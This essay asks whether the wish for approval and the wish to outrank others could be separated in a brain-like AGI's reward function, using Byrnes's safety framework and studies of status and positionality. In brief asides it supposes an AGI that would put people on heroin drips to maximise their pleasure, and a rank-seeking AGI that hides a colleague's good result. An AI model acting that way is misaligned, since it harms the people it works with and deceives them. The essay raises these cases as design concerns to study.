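# Separating the wish for approval from the wish to outrank others in brain-like AGI

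## Brain-like AGI and the two social motives

People want others to think well of them, and many also want others to think better of them than of other people. People use the word "status" for both wishes, but they are different motives, and in principle someone could have one without the other. The difference matters in practice to some AI safety researchers, who ask what would happen if programmers gave a machine social motives modelled on human ones, and whether they could include the first wish and leave out the second.

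Suppose a manager tells two engineers, Ana and Ben, in the same meeting and in nearly the same words, that their work this quarter was excellent. Both are pleased, but Ben would have been more pleased if the manager had praised only him. The manager's opinion of Ben would have been the same either way, so Ben is less pleased only because Ana was praised too.

Ana's reaction fits approval-seeking, which means wanting others to feel positively about oneself, whatever they feel about anyone else. Ben's looks like rank-seeking, which means wanting to stand above others, so that their losses count as one's own gains. But his reaction could have more innocent explanations. Ben may have concluded that this manager praises everybody, so he learned little from the compliment. Or perhaps only one promotion is coming and he needs the money for his mortgage. To tell these cases apart, one has to hold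 fixed everything Ben gets and vary only what Ana gets, which is difficult in practice.

### A machine that learns from a score

An artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be a machine able to do all the kinds of intellectual work that people do. Brain-like AGI is a hypothetical kind that learns and plans by the same broad principles as the human brain. The most developed account of its motives comes from Steven Byrnes, a physicist who turned to AI safety research. In *“Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety” series just finished*, he wrote that such a system would differ from any known algorithm but would, where safety is concerned, have much in common with actor-critic, model-based reinforcement learning.

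In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a numerical score called a reward, and becomes more inclined to do whatever scored high. A "model-based" system also learns to predict how the world will respond, so it can test a plan in thought before acting on it. One part of the system, the actor, proposes the next action or thought, and another, the critic, forecasts how much reward will follow. The system drops plans with poor forecasts. When the actual reward differs from the forecast, both parts adjust.

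Suppose such a machine has made an error in a client's accounts and has to decide whether to admit it. The actor proposes confessing, and the world model predicts that the client will be annoyed. The critic's forecast is then good or bad depending on what the machine has been rewarded for in the past, which might be saving money, making a client smile, or getting a wider smile from a client than a rival machine did.

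The code that awards those points is the reward function. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, give the example of the chess program AlphaZero, whose reward function awards +1 to the winner and −1 to the loser. All of the program's superhuman strategy develops from that reward function. Byrnes makes the converse point in *A new version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety” is out!* with MuZero, a related game-playing program. If someone sets its reward to zero in every situation, it will make random moves forever and will not start pursuing justice on its own.

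Programmers can write any code in this slot. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes (2026) calls this choice by far the most important point at which designers can intervene. He expects the wrong code to produce a capable machine with no concern for human welfare.

All this depends on Byrnes's prediction that developers will eventually build AI that works more like the brain. He doubts that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, will become true general intelligences. Many researchers disagree. A sympathetic scientist writing in the magazine Asterisk concedes that if they are right, Byrnes's model of the brain is of little use for understanding AI safety. The question about Ana and Ben would then apply only to people.

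### The part that learns and the part that rewards

Byrnes bases his model of brain-like AGI on the brain, which *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 3. Two subsystems* divides into two parts. The Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90 per cent of the brain by volume, including the cortex, hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum. It produces nothing useful at first and learns from experience. The Steering Subsystem is the remainder, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. Its rules are mostly hardwired, and one of its jobs is to send reward signals to the Learning Subsystem. Byrnes argues that humans and squirrels have vaguely similar learning algorithms in the cortex and grow up so differently largely because these signals differ. In his example, the human brainstem sends a reward for high social status, and the squirrel's sends one for burying nuts in the autumn.

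He adds that the illustration is oversimplified. This matters here because a hardwired circuit has no concept of status, a colleague or a quarterly review. People learn these concepts during life, and the genome cannot specify in advance which neurons will store them. The Asterisk writer gives the example of making a mistake in front of a scientist one admires. The shame comes in large part from a negative reward signal, yet the hardwired part contains nothing that corresponds to "scientist" or "respect". Cognitive scientists call this the symbol grounding problem, and any theory of an innate wish for approval has to solve it with crude components.

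A theory of an innate wish to come first also has yet to be worked out, though the ingredients for one may be enough. In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 13. Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes sketches an envy rule that issues a negative reward when a person is not happy and senses that someone else is. He calls it massively oversimplified. As written, the rule would not apply to Ben, who is happy because he has just had a compliment. But a similar rule could compare one person's happiness with another's without any concept of rank.

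The two-part division is a hypothesis that the Asterisk writer calls "far from validated in its details". The best recent support comes from atlases of the mouse brain that sort neurons by the genes they express. Chen and Macosko point out that deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem have the greatest variety of cell types, while the cortex and cerebellum, which hold far more neurons, repeat a smaller set of types. That is roughly what one would expect if the cortex is a general-purpose learner in many copies and the deep regions hold a long list of special rules. Chen and Macosko use the same names for the two parts as Byrnes does, and they include seeking social approval among the innate human drives. But the atlases only count cell types in mice, and they do not identify a group of cells for approval or for rank. The counts would look much the same if a single group served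 both motives.

Byrnes himself thinks that most evolutionary psychologists, including Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, would reject the claim that the cortex learns from scratch. If they are right and the cortex has built-in modules, it is quite conceivable that one of them tracks rank, and the source of Ben's bad evening may not be in the hypothalamus.

### Innate drives and learned desires

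An innate drive is a reward signal that the genome builds in, or that programmers build into a machine. A learned desire is something a person comes to want through experience. For example, people want to get out of debt because of what they have learned about debt, on top of innate drives such as hunger and, if Byrnes is right, the wish for others' good opinion.

One can also want a thing for its own sake or as a means to something else. In Byrnes's example of curiosity, an AGI trying to invent a better solar cell may look for surprises because they have helped before, even though it has no innate reward for finding them. From outside, this looks the same as innate curiosity until surprises stop being useful. Similarly, Ben may want to beat Ana because beating her feels good, or because the company promotes only one engineer a year. If the company starts promoting two, Ben will calm down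 only if all he wanted was the promotion. A designer has to remove an unwanted innate drive from the reward function, whereas a wish for rank as a means may fade once the situation changes.

Byrnes is quite sure that the wish for approval has an innate root. In the chapter on symbol grounding, he argues that children crave admiration from a remarkably young age, even when it gets them nothing. He thinks the wish is universal across cultures, but its strength varies a great deal from person to person, and it seems nearly absent in some psychopaths. That pattern is more like sensitivity to pain than like a useful strategy that everyone learns. He also says he would be much happier to hear that Tom Hanks secretly thinks highly of him than that some obscure government official does, even if the official could do more for his goals.

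These are observations from ordinary life, and nobody has quantified them. The Hanks example is weaker evidence than it seems, because a learned desire can outlast the benefits that produced it. People keep wanting money they will never spend, for example. The children are better evidence. But none of these observations distinguishes wanting to be admired from wanting to be admired more than someone else. A child who shouts "watch me" may want people to watch her, or may want them to watch her instead of her brother.

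### Approval, prestige, dominance and rank

Approval is a feeling that one person has about another, such as the good feeling the manager has when she thinks about Ben. Standing is a person's status in a group, and it has two main forms. Prestige is standing that others grant freely because they like or admire someone, such as a surgeon whose juniors seek out her advice. Dominance is standing that others concede because they fear the consequences of refusing, as with a surgeon who wrecks the careers of people who cross him. Rank is a person's place in the order, however they got there.

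Byrnes attributes the pursuit of prestige and the pursuit of dominance to different drives. In *Social drives 2* (2025), he proposes an innate signal called Approval Reward, which fires when someone who matters to us seems to feel good while thinking about us. He treats prestige-seeking as one of its results. He used to posit a separate drive to feel liked or admired, but now considers it part of Approval Reward. In *Social status part 2/2* and elsewhere, he attributes dominance-seeking to a drive to feel feared, which is not part of Approval Reward. In principle, programmers can avoid building in this kind of rank-seeking by leaving out the drive to feel feared, although an AGI could still learn that intimidation works.

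Prestige is harder to classify. Its definition involves no comparison, so ten colleagues could all admire one another, and each would have what an approval-seeker wants. But in practice the word also suggests a ranking with few places at the top, and someone who seeks prestige may care about the admiration or about the high rank. When Byrnes derives status-seeking from Approval Reward, he means wanting to be liked and admired, which isn't enough to explain Ben's trouble with Ana.

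### Where the design question comes from

*Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward*, part of a series Byrnes first published in early 2022, describes two routes to a safe AGI. In the first, designers choose a goal and try to make the AGI pursue it. In the second, researchers work out the innate drives behind human social and moral feeling, edit them, and install them in what Byrnes calls a social-instinct AGI. The second route has a precedent in people, some of whom behave well, while the first has no known working example. However, an AGI will have these instincts only if programmers build them in, and programmers who care only about competence have no need to do so. Byrnes points to high-functioning sociopaths, who understand the world well without some of the usual social instincts.

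In *Notes on technical alignment*, Byrnes considers an AGI whose only social drive is pleasure at other people's pleasure. He expects that a powerful one might end up strapping everyone to tables on heroin drips, because nothing else would give them as much pleasure. He hopes that a desire for approval would help prevent this. People who care how they appear to others come to take pride in being honest and helpful, and to respect what others want even when overriding those wishes would make the others happier.

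He names status-seeking, along with teenage angst and bloodlust, among the human traits that an AGI probably should not have. Yet he also says that Approval Reward produces prestige-seeking, so programmers who install it to get pride and honesty may get status-seeking too. How bad that would be depends on whether the machine wants approval or wants to outrank others. A machine that enjoys being liked can work alongside other machines and people, but one that minds when anyone else gets the credit has a reason to hide a colleague's good result.

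Whether programmers can copy the wish for approval without the wish to outrank others therefore depends on whether the two share a mechanism. If a separate rule like the envy rule produces rank-seeking, programmers can omit it without changing the approval drive. If one circuit produces both, copying the wish for approval also copies the wish to outrank, and weakening the wish to outrank also weakens the honesty and helpfulness that programmers copied the circuit to get. Or the wish to outrank may have no circuit of its own, and approval-seekers may learn it wherever approval is scarce. In that case, editing the reward function would not be enough without some control over the machine's surroundings.

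In *Two paths forward*, Byrnes is fairly optimistic that the circuit behind compassion for friends can be separated from the one behind picking fights and taking pleasure in others' misfortune, so designers could turn the second one down, possibly to zero. He expects side effects, and he allows that other prosocial and antisocial drives may be "profoundly inextricable". He once worried that a sense of fairness might grow out of the same innate reactions as jealousy, so that a machine without jealousy would have no intrinsic wish for equality either. The wishes for approval and for rank could be similarly hard to separate. Removing spite would not settle whether they can be separated, because spite is directed at enemies, and people may also want to outrank someone they like.

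## How to tell wanting approval from wanting to outrank others

Suppose someone could measure how much approval each member of a group receives. A person's wishes about it would then fit into a utility function, which is a formula that gives higher numbers to the outcomes the person prefers:

U_i = a·r_i + b·(r_i − R_i)

Here r_i is the approval that person i receives, and R_i is the average approval that the others in the group receive. The weight a measures how much the person cares about approval itself, and b measures how much they care about having more of it than others. The comparison term, which b multiplies, falls when others receive more approval. A pure approval-seeker has a b of 0 and a pure rank-seeker has an a of 0, but a person can have both wishes. Anderson and Hildreth (2016), in *Striving for superiority*, call the wish for approval itself individualist and the wish to have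 more than others competitive.

### Why effort doesn't reveal the motive

How hard people work for approval doesn't show whether they want approval itself or want to outrank others. If Ben earns one more unit of approval while everyone else's stays the same, his approval and his lead over their average both rise by one, so his utility rises by a + b. Someone with a = 1 and b = 0 values that unit exactly as much as someone with a = 0 and b = 1. Both will stay equally late to polish a report, so we can infer only the sum of the two weights from their effort.

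The same problem arises with feelings. In a laboratory experiment, Anderson and Hildreth told students that their group had rated their status at either 4 or 6 out of 7. A student who feels better with a 6 may be enjoying the respect or enjoying ranking above the others. So they also varied what they told each student about everyone else's ratings, to compare a group where everyone had a 6 with one where everyone had a 4.

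### Why only the comparison is zero-sum

In a group of n people, the leads, r_i − R_i, sum to zero. Ana's approval is added once, in her own lead, and subtracted in the leads of the other n − 1 people, where it has a weight of 1/(n − 1) in each average. The subtracted amounts add up to Ana's approval, so it cancels, and the same goes for everyone else's. If everyone has the same a and b, the group's total utility is therefore a times its total approval.

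In the table, Ana and Ben have a colleague, Chloe, and each person's lead stands in brackets after their approval.

| | At the start | Everyone gains 1 | Only Ana loses 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 (+3) | 9 (+3) | 6 (+1) |
| Ben | 6 (0) | 7 (0) | 6 (+1) |
| Chloe | 4 (−3) | 5 (−3) | 4 (−2) |
| Total | 18 (0) | 21 (0) | 16 (0) |

Total approval can go up or down, but the total lead stays at zero whatever happens.

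The proof is about leads, and it applies to utility only if everyone cares about leads equally. If Ben is the only one of the three who cares about rank, putting him first makes the group better off overall. The proof also assumes that everyone uses the same scale. Friedman suggests in *The Economics of Status* that status need not be zero-sum when people do not agree on one ranking. Suppose Ana scores 8 as a programmer and Ben 4, while Ben scores 8 as a presenter and Ana 4. If each cares only about their own speciality, both are ahead by 4. This makes the office happier, but Ana would still gain if Ben's reputation as a programmer got worse, so several scales don't remove the motive to harm a rival.

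### Counting places instead of gaps

Some people may care only about their rank, not the size of the gaps. Moldovanu, Sela and Shi (2007), in *Contests for Status*, score each person by the number of people below them minus the number above. At the start Ana scores +2, Ben 0 and Chloe −2. These scores also sum to zero, because each unequal pair adds one point to the higher person's score and takes one from the lower person's, while a tied pair adds nothing.

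Whom Ben has reason to harm depends on whether he cares about his rank or his lead over the others' average. If Ana's approval drops from 8 to 7, Ben's lead improves by half a point, but he is still second. If he cares only about rank, he would give up nothing for that drop, though he might give up a lot for the last small drop that puts her below him. He would also have no reason to harm Chloe, who is already behind him. If he cares about his lead, he gains as much from a two-point fall in Chloe's approval as from the same fall in Ana's.

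Hopkins (2021), in *Cardinal Sins?*, calls concern for rank ordinal and concern for the size of the gaps between people cardinal. In the ordinal models of spending on visible goods such as cars, higher spending at the very top does not change what people further down spend, while in the cardinal models it can push them to spend more. He mentions one study that tested the two directly, and a mixture of both fitted its data best.

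### Two tests

Each weight can be tested separately. The weight a can be found by offering to raise everyone's approval by the same amount. Leads don't change, so any benefit comes from the approval itself, and a pure rank-seeker would give up nothing for it.

To find b, let Ben pay a cost c, measured in units of utility, to lower Ana's approval by d. He might, for instance, spend an evening digging out an old mistake of hers and sending it to the manager anonymously. His own approval does not change. If he is a pure approval-seeker he has lost c and gained nothing, so he never pays, however low the price. If he compares, the others' average has fallen by d/(n − 1), which is worth b·d/(n − 1) to him, and he pays whenever

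b·d/(n − 1) > c

With b = 0.5, a fall of 2 in Ana's approval and three people in the group, Ben's gain is 0.5, so he will give up 0.3 for it but not 0.6. Chloe's lead improves by as much as Ben's, and she gives up nothing. If all three have the same weights, the group loses 2a + c, because Ana has lost approval that nobody else received and Ben has given up c.

The tester has to know whom Ben compares himself with, because the size of that group affects how much he gains when Ana's approval falls. If he compares himself with everyone in a group of 21, the same fall is worth only 0.05 to him, and he would probably leave her alone. That would not show that b is zero. If he compares himself only with Ana, the gain is 1, however many people work there.

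The test also requires the manager's approval of Ben to stay the same. If the manager has only one award to give, lowering Ana's standing may win it for Ben, so someone who wants only approval could also pay to lower it.

### The version for surveys

Researchers can't reasonably ask people to damage a colleague's reputation, so they usually ask them to choose between imaginary societies. In *How Much Do We Care About Absolute Versus Relative Income and Consumption?*, Alpizar, Carlsson and Johansson-Stenman (2001) did this with incomes. They asked students in Costa Rica to choose the society in which an imagined grandchild would be better off, so that the students would think less about their own circumstances. The students were also told that prices and goods were the same in both societies, so a higher relative income bought nothing extra and they had less reason to want it as a means to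 something else.

One of their formulas uses ratios instead of differences. If x is one's own amount and X is the others' average, utility is

v = x^(1−γ) · (x/X)^γ

where γ is the degree of positionality. At γ = 0 only the absolute amount x matters, and at γ = 1 only the ratio x/X does. In between, γ is the share of the benefit from a small raise that comes from being better off relative to others. The formula simplifies to x/X^γ. If a person is indifferent between societies A and B, setting the two utilities equal and taking logarithms gives

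γ = ln(x_B/x_A) / ln(X_B/X_A)

Anderson and Hildreth applied this to respect, on a scale from 1 to 7. In one choice they offered, option A gives you 5 and everyone else 6 on average, and option B gives you 4.5 and everyone else 4. The formula gives ln(4.5/5) / ln(4/6), or −0.105 / −0.405, which is about 0.26. Someone who picks B gives up half a point of respect to be ahead, so their γ is above 0.26, while someone who picks A has a lower γ.

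A single choice only bounds how much respect a person would give up for higher standing relative to others, so researchers vary the amount. Anderson and Hildreth used seven choices between options A and B. Option A stayed the same, and the others' average status in B was always 4, while one's own status in B ranged from 5 down to 3.33. At 5, a person gets the same respect in both options, so anyone with even a slight wish to be ahead should choose B. At 3.33, the ratio of one's own status to the others' average is the same in both options, so only someone who cares about nothing but that ratio would be indifferent.

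Alpizar and colleagues also use a version with differences, v = x − δX, in which δ is the amount one gives up divided by the fall in the others' average. For the same choice, δ is 0.5/2, or 0.25. Dividing the utility function above by a + b gives the same form, r_i − δR_i, with δ = b/(a + b). This δ describes the split between a and b, which cannot be inferred from effort.

For respect, the difference version is arguably safer because a status scale, unlike income, has no natural zero. Relabeling the scale from 1–7 to 0–6 leaves δ unchanged, but under the ratio formula it raises the last of the seven thresholds from 1.00 to about 1.06, which should be impossible.

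The scale may also measure a wish to get one's way. Anderson and Hildreth told participants that people tend to follow a high-status person's wishes and suggestions. Two people who disagree cannot both have their way, so a person might choose to be ahead to win arguments, without caring who is more admired.

### Disliking being below, and wanting equality

Ben might pay to lower Ana without any wish to be above her. He may just hate being below. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, separate the two with a formula for money that has one weight for each direction. For two people it is

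U_i = x_i − α·(the amount by which i is behind) − β·(the amount by which i is ahead)

With more people, Fehr and Schmidt average the gaps over the n − 1 others. A person with a positive α and a β of zero dislikes being behind and does not mind being ahead. If both are positive, the person wants equality. If β is negative, the person enjoys being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt believe such people exist but leave them out of the model because they would barely affect the outcomes of the experiments it is meant to explain. Hopkins includes them and shows that when being ahead feels exactly as good as being behind feels bad, the comparison reduces to one's own amount minus the average, which is the b term again.

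People who want equality can look very spiteful when they are behind. In the two-person model, someone with α = 4 is willing to give up a dollar to take $1.25 from the person ahead. They lose the dollar, but the gap narrows by 25 cents, which at α = 4 makes up for the loss.

Repeating the test from a tie can separate these motives. Suppose Ben has paid once to bring Ana down from 8 to 6, level with him, and can now pay again to bring her down to 4. If he only disliked being below her, he has no reason to pay again. If he wanted equality, he would rather pay to prevent the reduction. If he still wants to pay for it, he wants to be above her, whether he measures that by rank or by the size of the gap. The tie also resembles the original meeting, where the manager had praised them equally.

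One purchase made from a tie is still weak evidence. *Social Preferences* (Fehr and Charness, 2024), a review of this research, explains that identifying a person's type takes many choices, at different prices, with the person sometimes ahead and sometimes behind. Experimenters often make the choices anonymous and one-off so that nobody can be acting to protect a reputation or gain a later favour.

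Even then, a positive b describes only what someone wants now, not how they came to want it. Moldovanu and colleagues say that for their purposes it hardly matters whether people value rank directly or for what it brings. It does matter to someone designing reward functions. They also cite the economist Andrew Postlewaite's warning that a theorist who can adjust utility functions at will can explain anything.

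### Wanting recognition as an equal

In the *Discourse on Inequality* (1755), Jean-Jacques Rousseau contrasts *amour de soi*, the concern for one's own preservation, with *amour-propre*, a feeling that arises in society and inclines each person to think himself more important than anyone else. A meal satisfies *amour de soi* just as well if my neighbour has a bigger one, but *amour-propre* depends on how others regard me.

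Many readers took Rousseau's amour-propre to be simply a wish for superiority. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jean Jacques Rousseau*, more recent interpreters see it as a passion that can turn out well or badly. Nicholas Dent, in *Rousseau on Amour-Propre*, argues that a malign wish to stand above others is one form it can take and not part of its nature. Frederick Neuhouser (2016), in *Rousseau e a pulsão humana por reconhecimento (amour propre)*, points out that a relative position need not be a superior one, since it can also be an equal one. For example, I may want the respect due to me as a human being and be glad for everyone else to have it too.

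Wanting approval is easy to confuse with disliking unequal treatment. Suppose a manager is courteous to Ana and talks to Ben like a servant. Ben may resent this without wanting to be above her. If the manager then becomes just as rude to Ana, someone who only wanted equality should be content. But Ben is no better off, because he wanted to be treated with respect. He would gladly accept the manager being courteous to both of them.

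Scholars disagree about how far equal respect can satisfy *amour-propre*. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Neuhouser's *Rousseau's Theodicy of Self-Love* reports that Joshua Cohen and others think the passion is dangerous mainly when it becomes a wish to be better off than others, so the remedy is to cultivate equality. Neuhouser agrees with Timothy O'Hagan and Andrew Chitty that this is not enough, because people also want to be the best at something and to matter more than anyone else to the person they love. McLendon (2014) describes a related disagreement over whether the healthy form of the passion can cure the dangerous one.

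Neuhouser's reading also raises a harder problem for the utility function. He says that *amour-propre* is relative in two ways: it seeks a standing compared with others, and that standing consists in their opinions. Ana's wish, with b = 0, is relative only in the second way. But Neuhouser holds that wanting esteem already means wanting a certain position relative to others. If he is right, nobody can want esteem the way Ana does in the formula.

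Some kinds of esteem seem to lose their value when everyone receives them. Being called a brilliant surgeon means little if every surgeon is called brilliant. This is less plausible for simply being liked. A man can enjoy a friend's affection without checking how much the friend likes other people, and he would have no reason to pay to make the friend like them less.

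## Do people want respect, or more respect than others have?

A person may enjoy a friend's affection without checking who else gets it, but respect within a group could work differently. Anderson and Hildreth tested this with an experiment and a survey. They concluded that the students in the experiment cared only about having more respect than the rest of their group, and that the people in the survey cared about this roughly as much as about respect itself. If they are right, few people are like Ana. Their results show that people compare themselves with others, but the evidence that people want to outrank others is weaker than the conclusion suggests.

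### When everyone gets the same rating

Anderson and Hildreth brought students into the laboratory in groups of five. Each student filled in a personality questionnaire and took an emotion-recognition test, then saw invented scores for the others and used them to rate everyone's status. The experimenters then gave each student invented status ratings, in which her own rating was 4 or 6 and the others' average was 4 or 6. The students then reported their mood, self-esteem and satisfaction with life, which Anderson and Hildreth combined into one well-being score. They analysed data from 226 students.

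Students with a 6 felt better than students with a 4. Students also felt better when the others averaged 4 than when they averaged 6, and this effect was almost as large. But students in groups where everyone had a 6 felt no better than students in groups where everyone had a 4 (p = .81). If respect itself made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that big about 81 per cent of the time. Every lead is zero in both groups, so only the weight a, the wish for approval itself, could have made one group happier. Anderson and Hildreth say the result refutes the idea that the students had this wish.

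That is too strong, because failing to find an effect does not show there is none. In rough estimates from the published statistics, raising a student's own status from 4 to 6 increased well-being by about 0.53 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people in the same condition differ from one another). Lowering the others' status from 6 to 4 increased it by about 0.49, and raising everyone's increased it by only about 0.05. But the two equal groups had only about 113 students between them, so the true value of the last effect could plausibly be anywhere from −0.3 to 0.4. An effect near the top of that range would be substantial.

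The students also seem to have discounted their own ratings. Those with a 6 put their own status only 0.77 points higher than those with a 4 did, while the same change in the others' ratings raised students' estimates of the others' status by a full point. So in the groups where everyone had a 6, students apparently believed that the others had gained more than they themselves had. Taking the ratings at face value therefore makes the students look more competitive than they were. The share δ, which runs from 0 (no comparison) to 1 (only comparison), is about 0.92 based on the ratings and about 0.7 based on what the students believed. Neither figure is precise, but 0.7 is consistent with some wish for respect itself.

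A bigger problem is that students believed the ratings would decide who led the group in an exercise later in the session. A student with a 6 among 4s could expect to lead, a student with a 4 among 6s could expect not to, and a student in a group with equal ratings had about a one in five chance, whether the ratings were high or low. Someone who wanted only to lead would therefore have been happiest as the lone 6, unhappiest as the lone 4, and equally happy in the two equal groups, which is the pattern Anderson and Hildreth found. Some people want to lead because it puts them above others, but some want to lead because they have ideas about how to do the exercise.

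A 6 is also less informative when everybody has one. Ben had the same difficulty with the manager who might praise everyone. A student who learns that her group gave out nothing but 6s may conclude that the group is generous and that its real opinion of her is nothing special. She would be disappointed even if she cared only about that opinion, because the ratings were her only evidence of it.

An experimenter could deal with the leadership problem by drawing lots for the leader in front of the students. The information problem is harder, but it would help to let each student read a warm and specific comment about herself before she learns how the others did.

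### Being ahead or just not being behind

Even someone who compares themselves with others may only dislike being below them. To test whether students also enjoyed being above others, we can compare students with a 6 in groups where the others had 4s and in groups where the others also had 6s. They felt better among the 4s by about 0.37 standard deviations, with a p-value of .051, just above the usual cut-off of .05. Among students with a 4, raising the others from 4 to 6 lowered well-being by about 0.6 standard deviations. The experiment was too small to show whether the two effects differ, so being ahead may feel as good as being behind feels bad. But the experiment's evidence that people want to be above others is one borderline result.

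Anderson and Hildreth recruited 715 respondents online in the United States for the survey. Each respondent saw only one of the seven choices between option A (5 for you, 6 on average for everyone else) and option B, so earlier questions could not influence the answer.

| Your status in B (others have 4) | Chose B | Thought they would be happier in B |
|---|---|---|
| 5.00 | 75% | 75% |
| 4.75 | 66% | 70% |
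| 4.50 | 64% | 62% |
| 4.08 | 53% | 59% |
| 3.67 | 44% | 50% |
| 3.50 | 31% | 37% |
| 3.33 | 27% | 29% |

Anderson and Hildreth estimated a mean degree of positionality of 0.52 from the choices and 0.56 from the answers about happiness. They take this as evidence that people want superior status and will accept less respect to get it.

However, option A always puts you one point behind everyone else. Option B is almost equal at 4.08, and in the last three rows it also puts you behind, but by less. Nobody had to choose between being equal to others and being ahead of them. A person who only dislikes being behind (α of 1 and β of 0 in Fehr and Schmidt's formula) would choose B in the first four rows, and so would many people who want equality.

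The 27 per cent who chose B at 3.33 are harder to explain. They gave up 1.67 points of respect and were still behind. Some may hate a large gap enough to do this, but others probably misread the question or answered without much thought. A quarter of respondents also rejected B when choosing it would have lost them no respect, perhaps because they liked the idea of respected colleagues or because they weren't paying attention.

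Careless answers can distort the average because the method counts people who refuse B at 5.00 as having no positionality and people who accept it at 3.33 as having a positionality of 1. If every respondent had tossed a coin, the estimate would have been 0.50. Clearly not all of them did, since fewer chose B as it required giving up more respect. This decline is better evidence than the average. It shows that many people will give up some respect to improve their position, but most won't give up a lot.

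Anderson and Hildreth suggest that the survey showed less competitiveness than the experiment because people don't like to admit to being competitive. That may be true, but the experimental estimate is so imprecise that there may be no difference to explain. The survey also has a version of the leadership problem, since its description of status included having others follow one's wishes.

### Praise and scolding from a supervisor

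Solnick and Hemenway (1998), in *Is More Always Better?*, asked about something closer to the meeting with Ana and Ben. They asked people whether they would rather get more praise from a supervisor but less than others got, or less praise but more than others got. Praise was among the things for which the wish to have more than others was strongest, and holiday time was the one for which it was weakest.

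People also compare themselves with others much less when a supervisor is berating them than when the supervisor is praising them. Few respondents would accept more scolding in return for others getting even more. This counts against the idea that people care about their rank in a supervisor's esteem for its own sake, because the least-scolded person in an office ranks as high as the most-praised one. A scolding apparently hurts no matter who else gets one, while praise loses some of its value when everyone gets it.

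Part of the reason may be instrumental. Respondents said they wanted to be ahead for what it would bring them, as Ben might if only one promotion is available. This can't be the whole explanation, because being scolded less than others can also help when a company is deciding whom to dismiss. But it does make a preference for exclusive praise poor evidence of an innate wish for rank.

Binning and Huo (2014), in *Understanding Status as a Social Resource*, point out that a manager with one promotion to give can promote only one of two workers but can treat both with respect. People seem to act on this distinction when they decide what others get. In two studies that Binning and Huo describe, participants withheld wealth from others much more readily than they withheld respectful treatment. Participants in one of the studies tended to think that even racists should be treated decently.

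Binning and Huo also point out that people often take offence when someone similar to them gets better treatment for no good reason, because they see it as a sign that the group does not value them. De Cremer and Tyler, in *A Matter of Intragroup Status*, likewise hold that people learn from respect whether they belong to a group and how its members evaluate them. On this view, people compare their treatment with others' partly to learn where they stand. If a waitress is curt with me, I learn more about her opinion of me when I see her being attentive to the next table, since otherwise she might be curt with everyone. I can resent that opinion without wanting better service than the next table gets.

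### Evidence for a wish without comparison

Anderson and Hildreth conclude from their results that raising everyone's status would not be enough to relieve the harm of low status. One field experiment in Binning and Huo's review gives some reason to doubt this. Nurses whose pay had been cut had less trouble sleeping if their supervisors had been trained to treat staff fairly and respectfully. A trained supervisor presumably treats all her nurses better, so it is hard to see how the benefit could come from gaining rank over other nurses. The training covered fairness as well as respect, though, so respect may not explain the whole benefit.

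Anderson and Hildreth cite two earlier papers, Tyler and Blader's *Autonomous vs. Comparative Status* (2002) and Anderson, Willer and colleagues' *The Origins of Deference* (2012), as also suggesting that people want respect regardless of how much others have. They put little weight on either. They say Tyler and Blader measured status partly through extraneous things like performance at school. The 2012 studies, which Anderson led, found that many people preferred a middle or low rank in a group, especially if they thought they had little to offer it. But the participants may have named the rank they felt obliged to take rather than the one they wanted.

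That objection is fair. A new recruit who says he is happy at the bottom may want a higher rank and only be saying what the group expects of him. But someone who tries to rise may also be doing what ambitious colleagues or parents expect, without wanting to outrank anyone.

The UCLA dissertation *The Full Spectrum of Status Striving Motivation* identifies "stasis-strivers", workers who put sustained effort into their current job and avoid chances to move up. They are a counterexample to the claim that everyone strives for higher status. But they are only weak evidence that people can want respect without wanting to outrank others, because a higher post usually means more responsibility and a person may turn it down for that reason alone.

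The dissertation's work on conflict is more useful. People can treat a dispute over status as a fight over rank, which only one of them can win, or as a negotiation over respect, which both can have. The dissertation argues that someone who challenges a colleague's position will face less hostility if they make clear that they respect the colleague. If people cared only about their rank, this reassurance wouldn't matter to them, because the challenger would still be trying to take their place.

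Children can also take pride in themselves without looking down on anybody. Adults often make children proud by telling them they did better than others, which can leave the children wanting to be superior. Gürel, Brummelman and colleagues found in *Better Than My Past Self* that children who compared themselves with their past selves also felt proud, and that this comparison did not trigger a wish to be superior. Pride in one's own progress isn't the same as pleasure in someone else's approval, but parents can praise children for making progress as easily as for beating others.

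### Higher scores for everyone

Luffarelli, Gonçalves and Stamatogiannakis (2015), in *When Feedback Interventions Backfire*, ran a test similar to raising everyone's approval equally, but with performance scores. They raised or lowered a whole group's scores without changing anyone's rank, and made it clear that only rank would affect what each person got.

Researchers first asked 87 professors which student would be more satisfied, one who scored 7 in a class that averaged 8 or one who scored 4 in a class that averaged 5. Both students were at the 40th percentile. Eighty-five per cent of the professors chose the student with the 7. But when 54 postgraduates, whose school graded them on a curve, rated how satisfied a fellow student would be with one of these results, they gave slightly higher ratings for the 4 (2.48 against 2.13 on a seven-point scale). The difference was borderline (p =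 .054 on a one-tailed test, which is more lenient than a two-tailed one). When 70 students from the same programme, including those 54, could choose between the two results, 77 per cent took the 7.

People may choose one option when they see two side by side, but expect to be more satisfied with the other when they see each option alone. Surveys of positionality rely on side-by-side choices, which is a reason to be cautious about their results.

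In a second experiment, with 111 people, Luffarelli and colleagues also measured how strongly each participant tends to compare themselves with others. Each participant read about a character who had received a score in a class, a sports competition or a customer loyalty scheme, and rated how satisfied the character was. On average, high and low scores led to no difference in these ratings (p = .94), because participants reacted in opposite ways. Those who rarely compare themselves with others thought higher scores were more satisfying, while those who often do thought lower scores were more satisfying.

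The same could be true of Anderson and Hildreth's equal groups. If some students enjoyed living in a group of 6s and others disliked it, their reactions would cancel out in the average, and it would be wrong to conclude that nobody wanted respect for its own sake. Anderson and Hildreth checked whether age, sex, ethnicity and seven personality traits, including narcissism, made a difference. They found no consistent pattern and concluded that the competitive wish is much the same in everyone. But they did not measure the tendency to compare, the trait that mattered in Luffarelli's experiment, and 226 students are too few to rule out moderate differences.

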